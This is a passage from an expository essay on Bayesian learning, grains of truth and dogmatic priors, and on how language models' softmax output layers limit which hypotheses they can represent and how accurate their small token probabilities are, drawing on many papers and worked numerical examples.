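| Predictor of the 90% coin | Extra loss after 1,000 tosses | Extra loss after a million tosses | Credence that the long-run frequency is 90% |
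|---|---|---|---|
| Equal logits | about 531 bits | about 531,000 bits | stays at 0 |
| Laplace's rule | at most 10 bits | at most 20 bits | stays at 0, but predictions converge |
| Prior of 1/1000 on the 90% coin, the rest on a fair coin | at most 10 bits | at most 10 bits | tends to 1 |

The predictor in the last row typically needs only about 20 tosses to reach even odds between its two hypotheses. It would predict badly for a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, because neither hypothesis fits that coin.

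A grain of truth also limits how many mistakes the learner makes. Suppose the process is deterministic, so that P(x) = 1 for the string x that occurs, and the learner always predicts the most probable symbol. Each time it is wrong, it had given the symbol that occurred a probability of at most 1/2. After k mistakes, the learner's probability for the whole string is at most 1/2ᵏ, but the grain of truth keeps it at w or above. So k cannot exceed log₂(1/w). With a prior weight of one in a million, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however long the string is.

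Leike gives an example that separates this condition from absolute continuity. A process produces heads with probability 2/3 until the first tail and then behaves like a fair coin. A learner who expects a fair coin throughout has no grain of truth, because the learner's probability for a run of n heads is (3/4)ⁿ times the true probability. Yet absolute continuity holds, because a tail eventually comes with probability 1, and the learner's predictions are correct from then on.

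It is hard to include the truth among the hypotheses in the first place. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can do this for all computable hypotheses. Agents that learn about each other face a further difficulty, because each must give weight to a world in which the others are also making predictions about it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, made the grain of truth a central problem in their theory of such agents. They solved it for idealised agents using a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult it. Their result is an existence proof and does not show how to build a practical system.

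Another approach is to add hypotheses as people think of them. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed a version of this called open-minded Bayesianism. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that their proposal can lose the guarantee of merging with the true hypothesis, and revises it to keep a version of that guarantee.

### The dogmatic prior

Even a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good decisions when the learner's own choices determine what evidence it sees. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with the prior for AIXI mentioned earlier, which they called the dogmatic prior. They start with an ordinary prior that gives positive weight to every computable environment. They also choose a policy, which is a rule that prescribes an action in every situation. Any computable policy works, however foolish.

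They then add one more environment, which can be called the ruin world. As long as the agent follows the policy, the ruin world produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that the ordinary prior predicts. If the agent ever deviates, every reward from then on is zero. The dogmatic prior mixes the two in these proportions:

weight of the ruin world = 1 / (1 + ε)

weight of the ordinary prior = ε / (1 + ε)

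Here ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.01, the ruin world has about 99% of the weight and the ordinary prior about 1%. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, because the ordinary prior contains all of them.

Suppose that rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst 0. The agent compares its two options. If it follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same future, so the expected value is whatever the ordinary prior predicts, say 0.02. If it deviates, it expects nothing in the ruin world and at most 1 otherwise:

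value of deviating ≤ [1 / (1 + ε)] × 0 + [ε / (1 + ε)] × 1 = ε / (1 + ε)

With ε at 0.01, the agent expects a value of less than 0.01 from deviating. So it follows the policy when doing so has an expected value of 0.02, even if deviating would in fact bring the maximum reward. The same holds in every situation where following the policy has an expected value above ε.

Experience doesn't weaken the agent's belief in ruin. While the agent obeys, the ruin world assigns each observation the same probability as the ordinary prior does, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. Any reward above zero after a deviation would refute the ruin world, but the agent never deviates. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If the prescribed policy gets every third digit right, the agent is right only a third of the time, although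 random guessing would be right half the time.

However, this prior predicts what the agent observes almost as well as the ordinary prior does. By the bound above, its log loss is at most log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits, higher. AIXI also learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. A low prediction loss is therefore no evidence that an agent has correct beliefs about options it has never tried.

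Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this prior is unnatural, but a general way to exclude bad priors is hard to find. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, and which programs are short depends on the programming language. Requiring that language to be easy to translate into a standard one would still leave the choice of standard arbitrary.

Forced exploration is a more direct remedy. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, whereas an agent that sampled its actions from a softmax would sometimes deviate by chance. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent adds deliberate periods of exploration. In every computable environment, the average gap between its expected rewards and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero, whatever positive prior it started with. Leike proved a similar result for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment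 at random, weighted by its current credences, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Under the dogmatic prior, such an agent would occasionally pick an environment other than the ruin world and could then discover that deviating is safe.

Exploration can be dangerous because the ruin an agent expects is sometimes real. BayesExp must take some actions that it expects to be extremely harmful. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best policy from its current situation, so an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap that no policy could escape.

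### Belot's charge of arrogance

Gordon Belot raised a more general objection to the idea that an open-minded Bayesian will reach the truth. Suppose a Bayesian sees the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, one at a time, and wants to know whether the number is rational. A number is rational if its digits eventually repeat forever. No finite run of digits can settle this, because some rational numbers and some irrational numbers begin with that run.

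Belot considers priors that are open-minded in the sense that, whatever digits have appeared, some continuation would raise the credence in "rational" above one half and another would lower it below one half. With such a prior, some sequences would move the credence back and forth across one half forever, so it would never settle on either answer.

Belot shows that such sequences are typical in a topological sense, which a game can explain. Two players take turns adding a block of digits of any finite length. A set of endless sequences counts as typical if the second player can always force the result into it. If the prior is open-minded, the second player can add digits on every turn that raise the credence above one half and then more that lower it back below one half, so an open-minded Bayesian fails on a typical sequence.

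Closed-minded priors fail too. Under such a prior, after some run of digits, no further digits could raise the credence above one half, or none could lower it below one half. The agent then fails on every sequence that begins with that run and whose correct answer it can no longer accept. The equal-logit model is an extreme case. There are only as many rational numbers as whole numbers, and the model gives each one's endless sequence of digits a probability of zero, so its credence in "rational" is zero from the start and would remain zero even after a million 0s in a row.

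Yet every Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to its own eventual success, because the convergence theorems allow failure only on sequences to which its prior gives probability zero. Belot concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance. He also points out that any prior over an uncountable space of possibilities, such as the infinite sequences of digits, gives probability zero to some set that is typical in the topological sense, and no evidence can raise that probability.

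*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, 2018) replies that Belot's topological standard is self-defeating because it requires extreme opinions itself. In a topologically typical sequence of coin tosses, for example, the proportion of heads swings forever between values near 0 and near 1. Anyone guided by this sense of "typical" would be sure, before the first toss, that the proportion will never settle down. The paper proposes testing modesty instead by whether people with rival opinions respond to new facts in a way that can resolve their disagreement.

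*Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019) objects that this attacks conditions Belot never endorsed. It takes the stronger charge to be that Bayesianism forbids people to doubt their eventual success, when rationality should at least permit such doubt. This charge doesn't require anyone to treat topologically typical sequences as probable, so the example of the swinging frequencies doesn't refute it.

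Adam Elga had proposed an answer to this form of the charge. The convergence theorems assume countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians, following Bruno de Finetti, require this only for finite lists, so they can rationally give a positive probability to never reaching the truth. But they can then no longer appeal to the theorems as a general guarantee that evidence will correct their priors.

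## Hypotheses a model cannot represent

A model cannot represent a hypothesis if no setting of the model's internal state yields the predictions that the hypothesis makes. Evidence cannot raise the probability of such a hypothesis, though it can raise a prior of one in a million. Sometimes the gap comes from the training data, as it may in networks trained on only a few tasks, and sometimes it comes from the model's architecture.

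### The smallest example

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and each token's logit is the sum of these numbers multiplied by the token's own weights. Suppose the hidden state is a single number h, and the vocabulary has three tokens, "left", "middle" and "right", with weights −1, 0 and 1. The logits are then −h, 0 and h, so

probability of "middle" = 1 / (e^h + 1 + e^(−h))

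The probability of "middle" is never zero, but it cannot exceed 1/3, because e^h and e^(−h) multiply to 1 and their sum is therefore at least 2.

| h | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 0.0000002% | 0.005% | 99.995% |

The model can give "right" a probability arbitrarily close to 1, and with a negative h it can do the same for "left". It cannot give "middle" a probability close to 1, because earlier text affects the output only through h, and no value of h makes "middle" that likely.

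Suppose a Bayesian gives "the next token is always middle" a prior probability of one in a million and otherwise expects a uniform draw from the three tokens. After 13 middle tokens in a row, the Bayesian's credence in the rule is 61%. The model's probability for another middle token is still at most 1/3, even after a million middle tokens.

Further training could raise the weight of "middle" from 0 to 2, and a large h would then make "middle" nearly certain. But the weight of "right", which is 1, would now lie between the other two, so "right" could never get a probability above about 35%. When the hidden state is a single number, only the tokens with the lowest and highest weights can approach certainty.

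A second number removes the problem. If the tokens have the weights (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the hidden state (0, 10) gives "middle" a probability of 99.99%. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two numbers are enough for a vocabulary of any size, so a model can give the most likely token its correct probability as precisely as desired.

That proof shows what is possible in principle. One construction spaces the tokens' weight vectors evenly around a circle of radius 1. With 100,000 tokens, neighbours are so close that the hidden state would need a length of nearly three billion to give one token a probability of 99%. Real models use hidden states with thousands of numbers and do not need such extreme values.

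### The softmax bottleneck

Language models' vocabularies are much larger than their hidden states. Olmo 3 8B, an open model that Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) examined in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

In the three-token model, the probabilities obey a fixed relation whatever the text:

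log p(left) + log p(right) = 2 × log p(middle)

The same algebra shows that the number of independent relations of this kind in a larger model is at least its vocabulary size minus its hidden size minus one, which is 96,255 for Olmo 3 8B. The probabilities change with the hidden state, but they always satisfy every one of these relations.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) analyzes a table with a row for each context and a column for each word, containing the logarithms of the true probabilities. The table's rank is the smallest number of patterns whose weighted sums reproduce every row. The paper proves that if this rank exceeds the model's hidden size by more than one, the model's probabilities must differ from the true ones in at least one context, however it is trained. It also conjectures that the table for natural language has a high rank. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low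 Rank Structure* (2025) reports that models' predictions still have low-dimensional structure when they cover longer sequences instead of just the next token.

The theorem shows that an error exists somewhere, but not whether it is large enough to matter. Other output layers can relax the limit, but according to *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), the standard softmax is still the most popular choice for modern models.

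### Tokens that can never rank first

The worst case would be a large vocabulary full of tokens like "middle", whose weights are a weighted average of other tokens' weights. The logit of such a token is the same weighted average of those other tokens' logits. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so some other token always has at least as high a probability, and the probability of the averaged token can never exceed one half.

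Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that could never rank first. They found some in 13 models, all machine-translation systems. The affected tokens were very rare, and the researchers thought them unlikely to affect output quality.

There are so few because a space with many dimensions has much more room at its edges. In one dimension, every point except the two at the ends lies between others. In a high-dimensional space, Finlayson and colleagues note, random points are likely all to lie at corners of the shape they span, even when they far outnumber the dimensions.

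A hypothesis may also specify how probability divides among several likely tokens, which is a stronger requirement than which token ranks first. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove bounds showing that even random output weights allow accurate probabilities for the top m tokens, for fairly large m. Their experiments on random and trained weights support this. They also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained output layer can specify.

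Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, consider a simpler case: distributions that divide the probability equally among k tokens and give the rest nothing. To represent every such distribution, an output layer needs a hidden size of at least 2k. Ideally chosen weights achieve this minimum, although softmax only approaches the zeros. For k = 1, the hidden state needs at least two numbers, which is why the one-number model failed. With such weights, a hidden size of 4,096 would be enough for any set of up to 2,048 tokens. Random weights need a somewhat larger hidden size, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the ratio of vocabulary size to k.

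Another example is the hypothesis that the next token is drawn at random from a list of 5,000 names, each a single token. For some lists of that length, a model with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers cannot give every listed token a higher logit than every unlisted one. Whatever the hidden state, some weighted average of the listed tokens' logits equals some weighted average of the unlisted tokens' logits, so at least one unlisted token has a logit as high as that of a listed one. The resulting error may be small, since each name has only 0.02% of the probability. The model cannot represent the hypothesis exactly, but it may be able to approximate it closely.

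### What the bottleneck leaves open about the tail

Accurate probabilities for the most likely tokens do not guarantee accurate probabilities for the many unlikely ones. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can set at most 4,096 quantities independently. Once those numbers are chosen to fit the probabilities that matter most for prediction, the output weights largely determine the rest.

Finlayson and colleagues show how tight this restriction is by counting how many rankings of the whole vocabulary, from most to least probable, a model can produce. Seven tokens have 5,040 possible rankings. With a hidden state of three numbers, one randomly chosen set of output weights could produce only 352 of them, about 7%. In larger models, the proportion is close to zero.

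Short rankings of the top tokens are far less restricted than full rankings. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 8B, which has slightly different output weights, could match the first 2,480 places of a ranking that the original model produced for a random document, but not the first 2,481. In a much smaller model, Pythia 70M, a single training step changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, yet afterwards the model could no longer produce any of the 100 full rankings recorded before the step.

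The small probabilities therefore should not be read as separate estimates for each token. The output layer may be unable to distinguish two hypotheses that differ only in the probabilities they assign to thousands of rare tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) uses the output weights to identify tokens whose probabilities may be wrong for this reason, so that a sampling rule can avoid them.

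### Hypotheses that training does not reach

A model may also be able to represent a hypothesis that its training never finds. Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text is one symbol repeated. With suitable weights, a transformer could predict these texts almost perfectly after the first symbol. They trained one with a hidden size of 576 on 41 million tokens of this language, varying the number of symbols from 1,024 to 131,072.

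Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew. With 16,384 symbols, a sample that began with one symbol kept repeating it. With 131,072 symbols, none of the learning rates tested worked properly, and the sample switched to other symbols almost at once. The model could represent the hypothesis "this text repeats its first symbol", and every text in the training data fit it.

Godey and Artzi blame the output layer. Training computes a correction for every logit and passes these corrections back through the output layer to the smaller hidden state. In five families of real models, this step removed 95–99% of the size of the correction. The repetition experiment doesn't isolate the output layer as the cause, because a larger vocabulary also means fewer examples of each symbol, about 300 instead of 40,000. A second experiment is more convincing because its two-billion-parameter models shared the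 same main network and differed only in how many dimensions the output layer could use. The model with 4,096 dimensions reached a given loss 16 times faster than the one with 32.

Predictions spread over many tokens also use more of a model's capacity. In a simplified output layer, Zucchet and colleagues found that the number of contexts whose predictions the layer can store falls roughly in proportion to k, the number of equally likely next tokens. A model could therefore be able to represent each of many such distributions separately but not store them all at once.

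### Putnam's diagonal argument

No improvement to the output layer would let a model learn every rule. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap's inductive logic shows why. We can use any predictor that a computer can run to build a sequence of coin tosses. At each step, we compute the predictor's probabilities for the next toss and add the less probable outcome, or heads if they are equal. A computer can generate this sequence because it can run the predictor. Yet the predictor never gives the outcome that occurs a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the rule.

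The argument is called diagonal because the sequence departs from the predictor's expectation at every step, much as Georg Cantor's diagonal proof builds a number that differs from each number on a list. For simple predictors, the result is easy to work out:

| Predictor | Sequence it never learns | Probability it gives each toss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal logits | heads for ever | 1/2 |
| Laplace's rule | heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on | 1/3 to 1/2 |
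| Half on that alternating sequence, half on Laplace's rule | tails, heads, then heads and tails alternating | 1/4 to 1/2 |

The last row adds the sequence that defeated Laplace's rule as an explicit hypothesis. The new predictor can handle that sequence, but the same construction produces another one that defeats it. The predictor loses at least one bit on every toss of this new sequence. A small prior cannot explain that loss, because any positive prior weight on the sequence (a "grain of truth") would limit the total number of bits lost.

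Given a softmax model with fixed weights, the construction starts with a text and repeatedly appends the least probable next token. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, so the appended token never has a probability above 0.0004%, and the model's log loss is about 18 bits or more per token.

A real model reads only a limited number of earlier tokens, so this text must eventually start to repeat itself, although the cycle may be longer than anything anyone will ever write. The same limit creates a more ordinary gap when a text repeats a random block longer than the stretch the model can read, because the token it needs to copy is always out of view.

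The argument also applies to a model that keeps training as it makes predictions, because the model and its training procedure together form another computable predictor, which has an unlearnable sequence of its own. The same is true of any human reasoner, if a computer could in principle reproduce human reasoning. The result is therefore not an objection to softmax in particular. A prior that covers every computable sequence can be defined mathematically, but no computer can calculate it exactly.

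The sequence also depends on the predictor it defeats. Another program can predict it perfectly by running the first predictor and choosing the less probable outcome. For a large language model, such a sequence would probably be nonsense that nobody has a reason to predict. But a predictor can also fail on ordinary sequences, as Laplace's rule does on simple alternation. Every predictor must miss some sequences, and how much Putnam's argument matters in practice depends on which ones.

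### The catch-all hypothesis

If nobody can list every theory in advance, a reasoner needs a way to add theories later. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony, developing an idea he traced to Putnam, proposed that Bayesians work with the theories people have seriously put forward and reserve some probability for the rest. This reserved probability goes to the catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories now under consideration is true.

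*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who thinks that each dish from a careful kitchen has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella and each dish from a careless one a 20% chance. All five dishes tested are positive. The probability of that is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so a standard Bayesian with equal priors becomes almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But the inspector now wonders whether the test strips were contaminated, which would make every result positive.

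A standard Bayesian cannot count the five results as support for the new idea that the strips are contaminated, because the two original hypotheses already shared all the probability. Most people would think the results support it strongly.

The catch-all hypothesis, "something else", provides a share of the probability, but it makes no definite prediction. "The strips are contaminated" predicts five positive results with certainty, while no calculation can settle how probable those results are if "something else" is true. Shimony recommended giving the catch-all no numerical prior.

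Wenmackers and Romeijn worked out several versions of this open-minded Bayesianism. Their "vocal" version writes the catch-all's prior as an unknown, τ, and multiplies the priors of the explicit hypotheses by 1 − τ. Because τ is unknown, the inspector cannot calculate a numerical probability for any hypothesis. But τ cancels in a comparison of two explicit hypotheses, so the inspector can still say that a careless kitchen is more than three million times as probable as a careful one. The "silent" version leaves the catch-all out of the calculation and treats every probability as conditional on the current list of hypotheses. A hybrid version leaves out the catch-all during ordinary learning and brings it back only when someone proposes a new theory.

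In the hybrid version, the new theory takes part of the catch-all's prior. The reasoner then recalculates as though the theory had been on the list from the start. If the theory that the strips are contaminated has a prior of 1% within the new list, the five old results raise that to 98.4%. The odds between the two original hypotheses do not change.

### How to admit a theory without losing the truth

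This openness to new theories can prevent learning. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Tom Sterkenburg and Rianne de Heide consider what happens when people keep proposing false theories after the true one is on the list.

Suppose a fair coin has been tossed 100 times, and someone proposes a theory that exactly these results were bound to occur. The theory gives the past tosses a probability of 1, whereas the true hypothesis gives them about 10⁻³⁰. Even with a prior of one in a billion, the new theory ends up with almost all of the posterior probability. If it also gives heads a 90% probability on the next toss, the reasoner will do roughly the same. Later tosses can discredit the theory, but by then somebody may have proposed another. Each new theory can have half the prior of the one before it and still come to dominate the posterior, provided its inventor waits about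 one toss longer each time.

The philosopher John Earman had worried about the opposite problem, that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares of the catch-all and stand little chance. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that theories made to fit past data can easily get too much. Their remedy has these steps:

1. Reserve a definite amount of prior probability for theories that nobody has proposed yet.
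2. Update the theories on the current list by Bayes' rule.
3. When a new theory arrives, take its prior from the reserve and shrink the reserve by the same amount.
4. Treat the new theory as though it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the reasoner did, whatever it implies about those data.
5. From then on, judge it by its predictions like any other theory.

Step 4 means that a hypothesis gains nothing from fitting what has already happened. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that if the true hypothesis is ever added to the list, the reasoner's probabilities for the next outcome converge to the true ones with probability 1, even if false hypotheses keep being added forever. They leave open whether the same holds for predictions further ahead.

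The table shows the downside of these rules if the inspector follows them. It assumes that contaminated strips enter the list with a 1% share and that every further dish also tests positive.

| Method | On admission | After 3 more dishes | After 6 more dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid version | 98.4% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| Sterkenburg and de Heide's version | 1% | 56% | 99.4% |

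The cautious method leaves out five results that most people would count as good evidence. The delay hardly matters in a restaurant, where more tests are easy to run, but it could matter a great deal for a theory of a unique event, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs, for which we already have nearly all the evidence. The method also doesn't specify who invents the new theories or when a list needs another one.

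A softmax model gives every unexpected token some probability, but these small probabilities do not act as a catch-all. Step 3 requires that a new theory be able to take over the reserved probability and then make its own predictions, and a model with fixed weights can follow only the rules its weights already allow.

### Stating a theory and predicting with it

Softmax gives every string of text a positive probability, including any string that states a theory. It may therefore seem that a language model can represent every theory that people can write down.

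The three-token model can be used to test this reply. Let "left" stand for 0 and "right" for 1, so that the model can write English in binary. The sentence "The middle token is certain" has 27 characters and takes 216 binary digits, eight per character. If h is set to 10 or −10 as each digit requires, the model writes the whole sentence with a probability of 99%. But it still can't give "middle" a probability above 1/3 as the next token, so a model can state a theory almost without fail and be unable to predict as the theory does.

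Putnam's construction gives another example. "The next token is always the one this model finds least probable" is a short English sentence that a language model could easily produce. But no model can follow this rule in its own next-token probabilities, because whichever token it made most probable would no longer be the least probable.

Even correct answers can be misleading. General relativity explains why the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun shifts by an extra 43 arcseconds per century. A model may complete a sentence about this shift correctly because the figure appears in many books. Predicting that text correctly would show little about whether the model could apply the theory to a planet that no book describes.

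The reply has some force when a model can reason in writing before it answers, because the model can then use some theories that its next-token probabilities alone would exclude. It can read a statement of such a theory, work out the consequences step by step, and write down what the theory predicts. The three-token model could use its code to write "the next token will be middle" with high probability, although it cannot give that token a high probability directly.

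But a reasoner who can calculate what a theory predicts may still give the theory no weight. A physics student can compute orbits in an Earth-centred system without taking the system seriously. To count as open-minded about a theory, a model would also have to rely on it more as the theory's predictions succeed. Putnam's argument also applies to written predictions. If a program reads each prediction and produces a different outcome, the model will be wrong every time, however long it reasons first.

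## How small and how accurate the tail probabilities are

Even if a model can represent a hypothesis, the hypothesis may start with a tiny probability. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the amount of evidence needed to raise it:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Its base-2 logarithm measures the evidence in bits, so an observation that is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false provides one bit. Raising a prior of 10⁻³⁰ to even odds takes about 100 bits, because 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰.

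| Likelihood ratio of each observation | Bits per observation | Observations to reach even odds from 10⁻⁶ | Observations to reach even odds from 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 145 | 725 |
| 1.01 | 0.014 | 1,389 | 6,943 |

The evidence required grows only logarithmically as the prior shrinks, so overcoming a prior of 10⁻⁶⁰ takes twice as much evidence as overcoming one of 10⁻³⁰. In principle, evidence can overcome any positive prior.

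But the table assumes that the observations are independent, and those in a single prompt often are not. Suppose a user pastes in a hundred laboratory reports that support a hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is false, there may be one chance in a thousand that someone would paste in those reports, for example because they invented them to test the model. The reports are then at most a thousand times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so together they provide at most 10 bits of evidence. That would raise a prior of 10⁻³⁰ only to 10⁻²⁷, and more reports from the same user might hardly help.

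Prompt length is another limit, since 6,943 weak reports of 200 tokens each would take up about 1.4 million tokens. A prior of 10⁻³⁰ may therefore be zero in practice within one prompt, even if a longer record from many independent sources could overcome it.

### Why a string's probability is not a credence

These calculations apply to the prior of a hypothesis, not to the tiny probability of a long text that states it. A 500-token account of photosynthesis that averages 3 bits per token has a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, but nobody needs 1,500 bits of evidence to believe it, because most of those bits reflect the author's choice of words.

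Comparing the probabilities of two passages that differ in a single claim removes most of the effect of wording. Even then, the comparison measures what people write, which can differ from what is true. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green. This is probably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana.

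Wagner and Abend distinguish three distributions that a model's output might be meant to match. In their example, a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, but 75% of the texts that report a toss say "heads" because writers like that word.

| Distribution | What it describes | Ideal probability of "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | how such texts continue | 75% |
| Event | how the coin lands | 60% |
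| Response | the best single guess about an unseen toss | 100% |

The last row follows from the aim of being right as often as possible. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads on 60% of occasions and tails on the rest is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An ideal guesser would therefore never answer "tails", despite being 40% confident that the coin landed tails. A token probability near zero can thus result from a policy about what to answer rather than from a near-zero credence.

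Pretraining teaches a model to predict large amounts of text, so it targets the completion distribution. Later training on good answers and human preferences moves the model towards the response distribution. Wagner and Abend therefore criticise studies that treat the probability of generating an answer as the model's confidence in it. A model that states a person's birth date without qualification and one that adds that it is unsure should both give the same date every time, provided no other date is more likely.

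They conclude that only one common method, asking a model to state a probability, targets the event distribution. Stated probabilities also have problems, such as sensitivity to the order of the options.

This argument is about ideal models. Actual outputs are likely to be a blend, because real training data mix reports by people who saw an outcome with guesses by people who did not, and preference training usually penalizes moving far from the pretrained model. The coin example is still a problem for any account that takes credences directly from next-token probabilities, as Hofweber and colleagues propose, because the same model could give "tails" a probability of 25% when continuing a story and almost zero when answering a question.

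### Impossible and inconceivable events

String probabilities can also separate claims that people consider equally unlikely. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2024) studies the difference between impossible and inconceivable events. Levitating a feather with one's mind is impossible but easy to imagine in a story, whereas levitating one with the number five makes no sense even in a story.

An expanded version, *Shades of Zero* (2025), reports that people distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones. But when people rated how likely the events were, they overwhelmingly put both kinds at the bottom of the scale, and the ratings for the two kinds were statistically indistinguishable. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of the distinction, that people estimate an event's likelihood and call the event inconceivable when that likelihood is below some cut-off.

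The researchers then tested whether the statistical patterns of language are enough to distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones, using the probabilities that language models assign to descriptions of the events. The probabilities separated the two categories and were generally lower for inconceivable events.

Small probabilities in these models therefore contain information. But the models separated events that people had rated as equally unlikely, which suggests that the information is not mainly about likelihood. People write about telekinesis in novels and deny it in science articles, whereas hardly anyone writes about lifting things with a number. A model could learn that difference from text without learning whether either event could happen. *Shades of Zero* leaves open whether people treat the difference between such events as one of degree or of kind.

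### Measuring the accuracy of small probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so a model's estimate of it can't be checked directly. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by training a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treating it as the source of an artificial language. They could then calculate the true probability of every sentence in that language. They trained new models on a million sentences sampled from the GPT-2 model and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 further samples.

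The new models usually gave these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was greater for rarer sentences. Some shortfall is inevitable. On samples from the true distribution, the average of log(model probability / true probability) equals minus the model's excess log loss, so it is negative for every imperfect model.

LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model gave heavily edited sentences too much probability, even compared with unedited sentences that were equally rare in the artificial language. It did not give too much to the most common sentences. In effect, the model shifted probability from unusual but well-formed sentences to nonsense.

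More data reduced the shortfall, but progress had nearly stopped by 30 million training sentences. A medium-sized GPT-2 learned almost exact probabilities for its training sentences within about five passes, yet it continued to underestimate the probabilities of new ones. These models were small by current standards, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about models in use today. On the other hand, the test was easier than learning English, because the sentences were generated by the same kind of network as the learners.

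In a cloze task, participants read the start of a sentence and supply the next word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares human responses to 3,085 sentence openings, each with at least 100 responses, with probabilities from Pythia, a family of open models released in 2023. The models tested range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

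The largest model fitted best, with a correlation of 0.49 between its probabilities and the human proportions. On average, it was reasonably accurate for words that only 1% of people gave and for words that everyone gave. Its errors were largest in between. It assigned a probability of only about 25% to words that three-quarters of people gave.

Part of this gap may come from the task. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people gave nouns such as "hive", while the top five guesses of a smaller Pythia model included "new", which could sensibly begin "new hive". But when Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the model's probabilities to add up to 1 over the words people had given, the model still mostly underestimated those words.

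With about 100 responses per sentence, a cloze study cannot distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million. Reading behaviour provides indirect evidence about that range. Language model probabilities are better than cloze proportions at predicting how much effort readers spend on a word. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) presents evidence for three reasons: model probabilities have finer resolution, they distinguish between words with similar meanings, and they are accurate for low-frequency words. This is good evidence that differences among small probabilities are informative, but it doesn't establish that a word with a model probability of one in a million occurs once in a million such contexts.

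### Why rare words are hard to learn

Such accuracy is difficult because a few words are very common and a great many are rare, so even a huge body of text contains many words only once. A word that appears once in a million words may have a true frequency of one in a million, or it may have a frequency of one in ten million and have appeared by chance.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which the frequency of the word ranked i is proportional to 1/i^α. The total probability of words seen exactly once shrinks slowly as the sample size m grows. For an unlimited vocabulary and α above 1, it is roughly proportional to

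m^(1/α − 1)

Cutting the total to a tenth therefore takes a thousand times as much data when α = 1.5, and a hundred thousand times as much when α = 1.25. A larger sample gives more accurate frequencies for some rare words, but it also includes new ones.

The paper uses this to explain why generated text can deteriorate. The model has to give the many rare tokens some probability. If it samples one that does not fit, it has to continue from unfamiliar text, and its next predictions become less certain. The usual remedy is truncated sampling.

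Log loss does little to correct individual errors in the tail. Suppose a token's true probability is one in a billion and a model gives it one in a million. This overestimate adds only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ bits to the average loss per prediction in that context. The opposite error, one in a billion when the truth is one in a million, adds about 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ bits. But if the model overestimates 100,000 tokens at one in a million each, they take 10% of the probability from the others, and the loss rises by about 0.15 bits. Training therefore puts much more pressure on the total probability of the tail than on how that probability is divided among tokens.

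### Estimating probabilities when no sample shows the event

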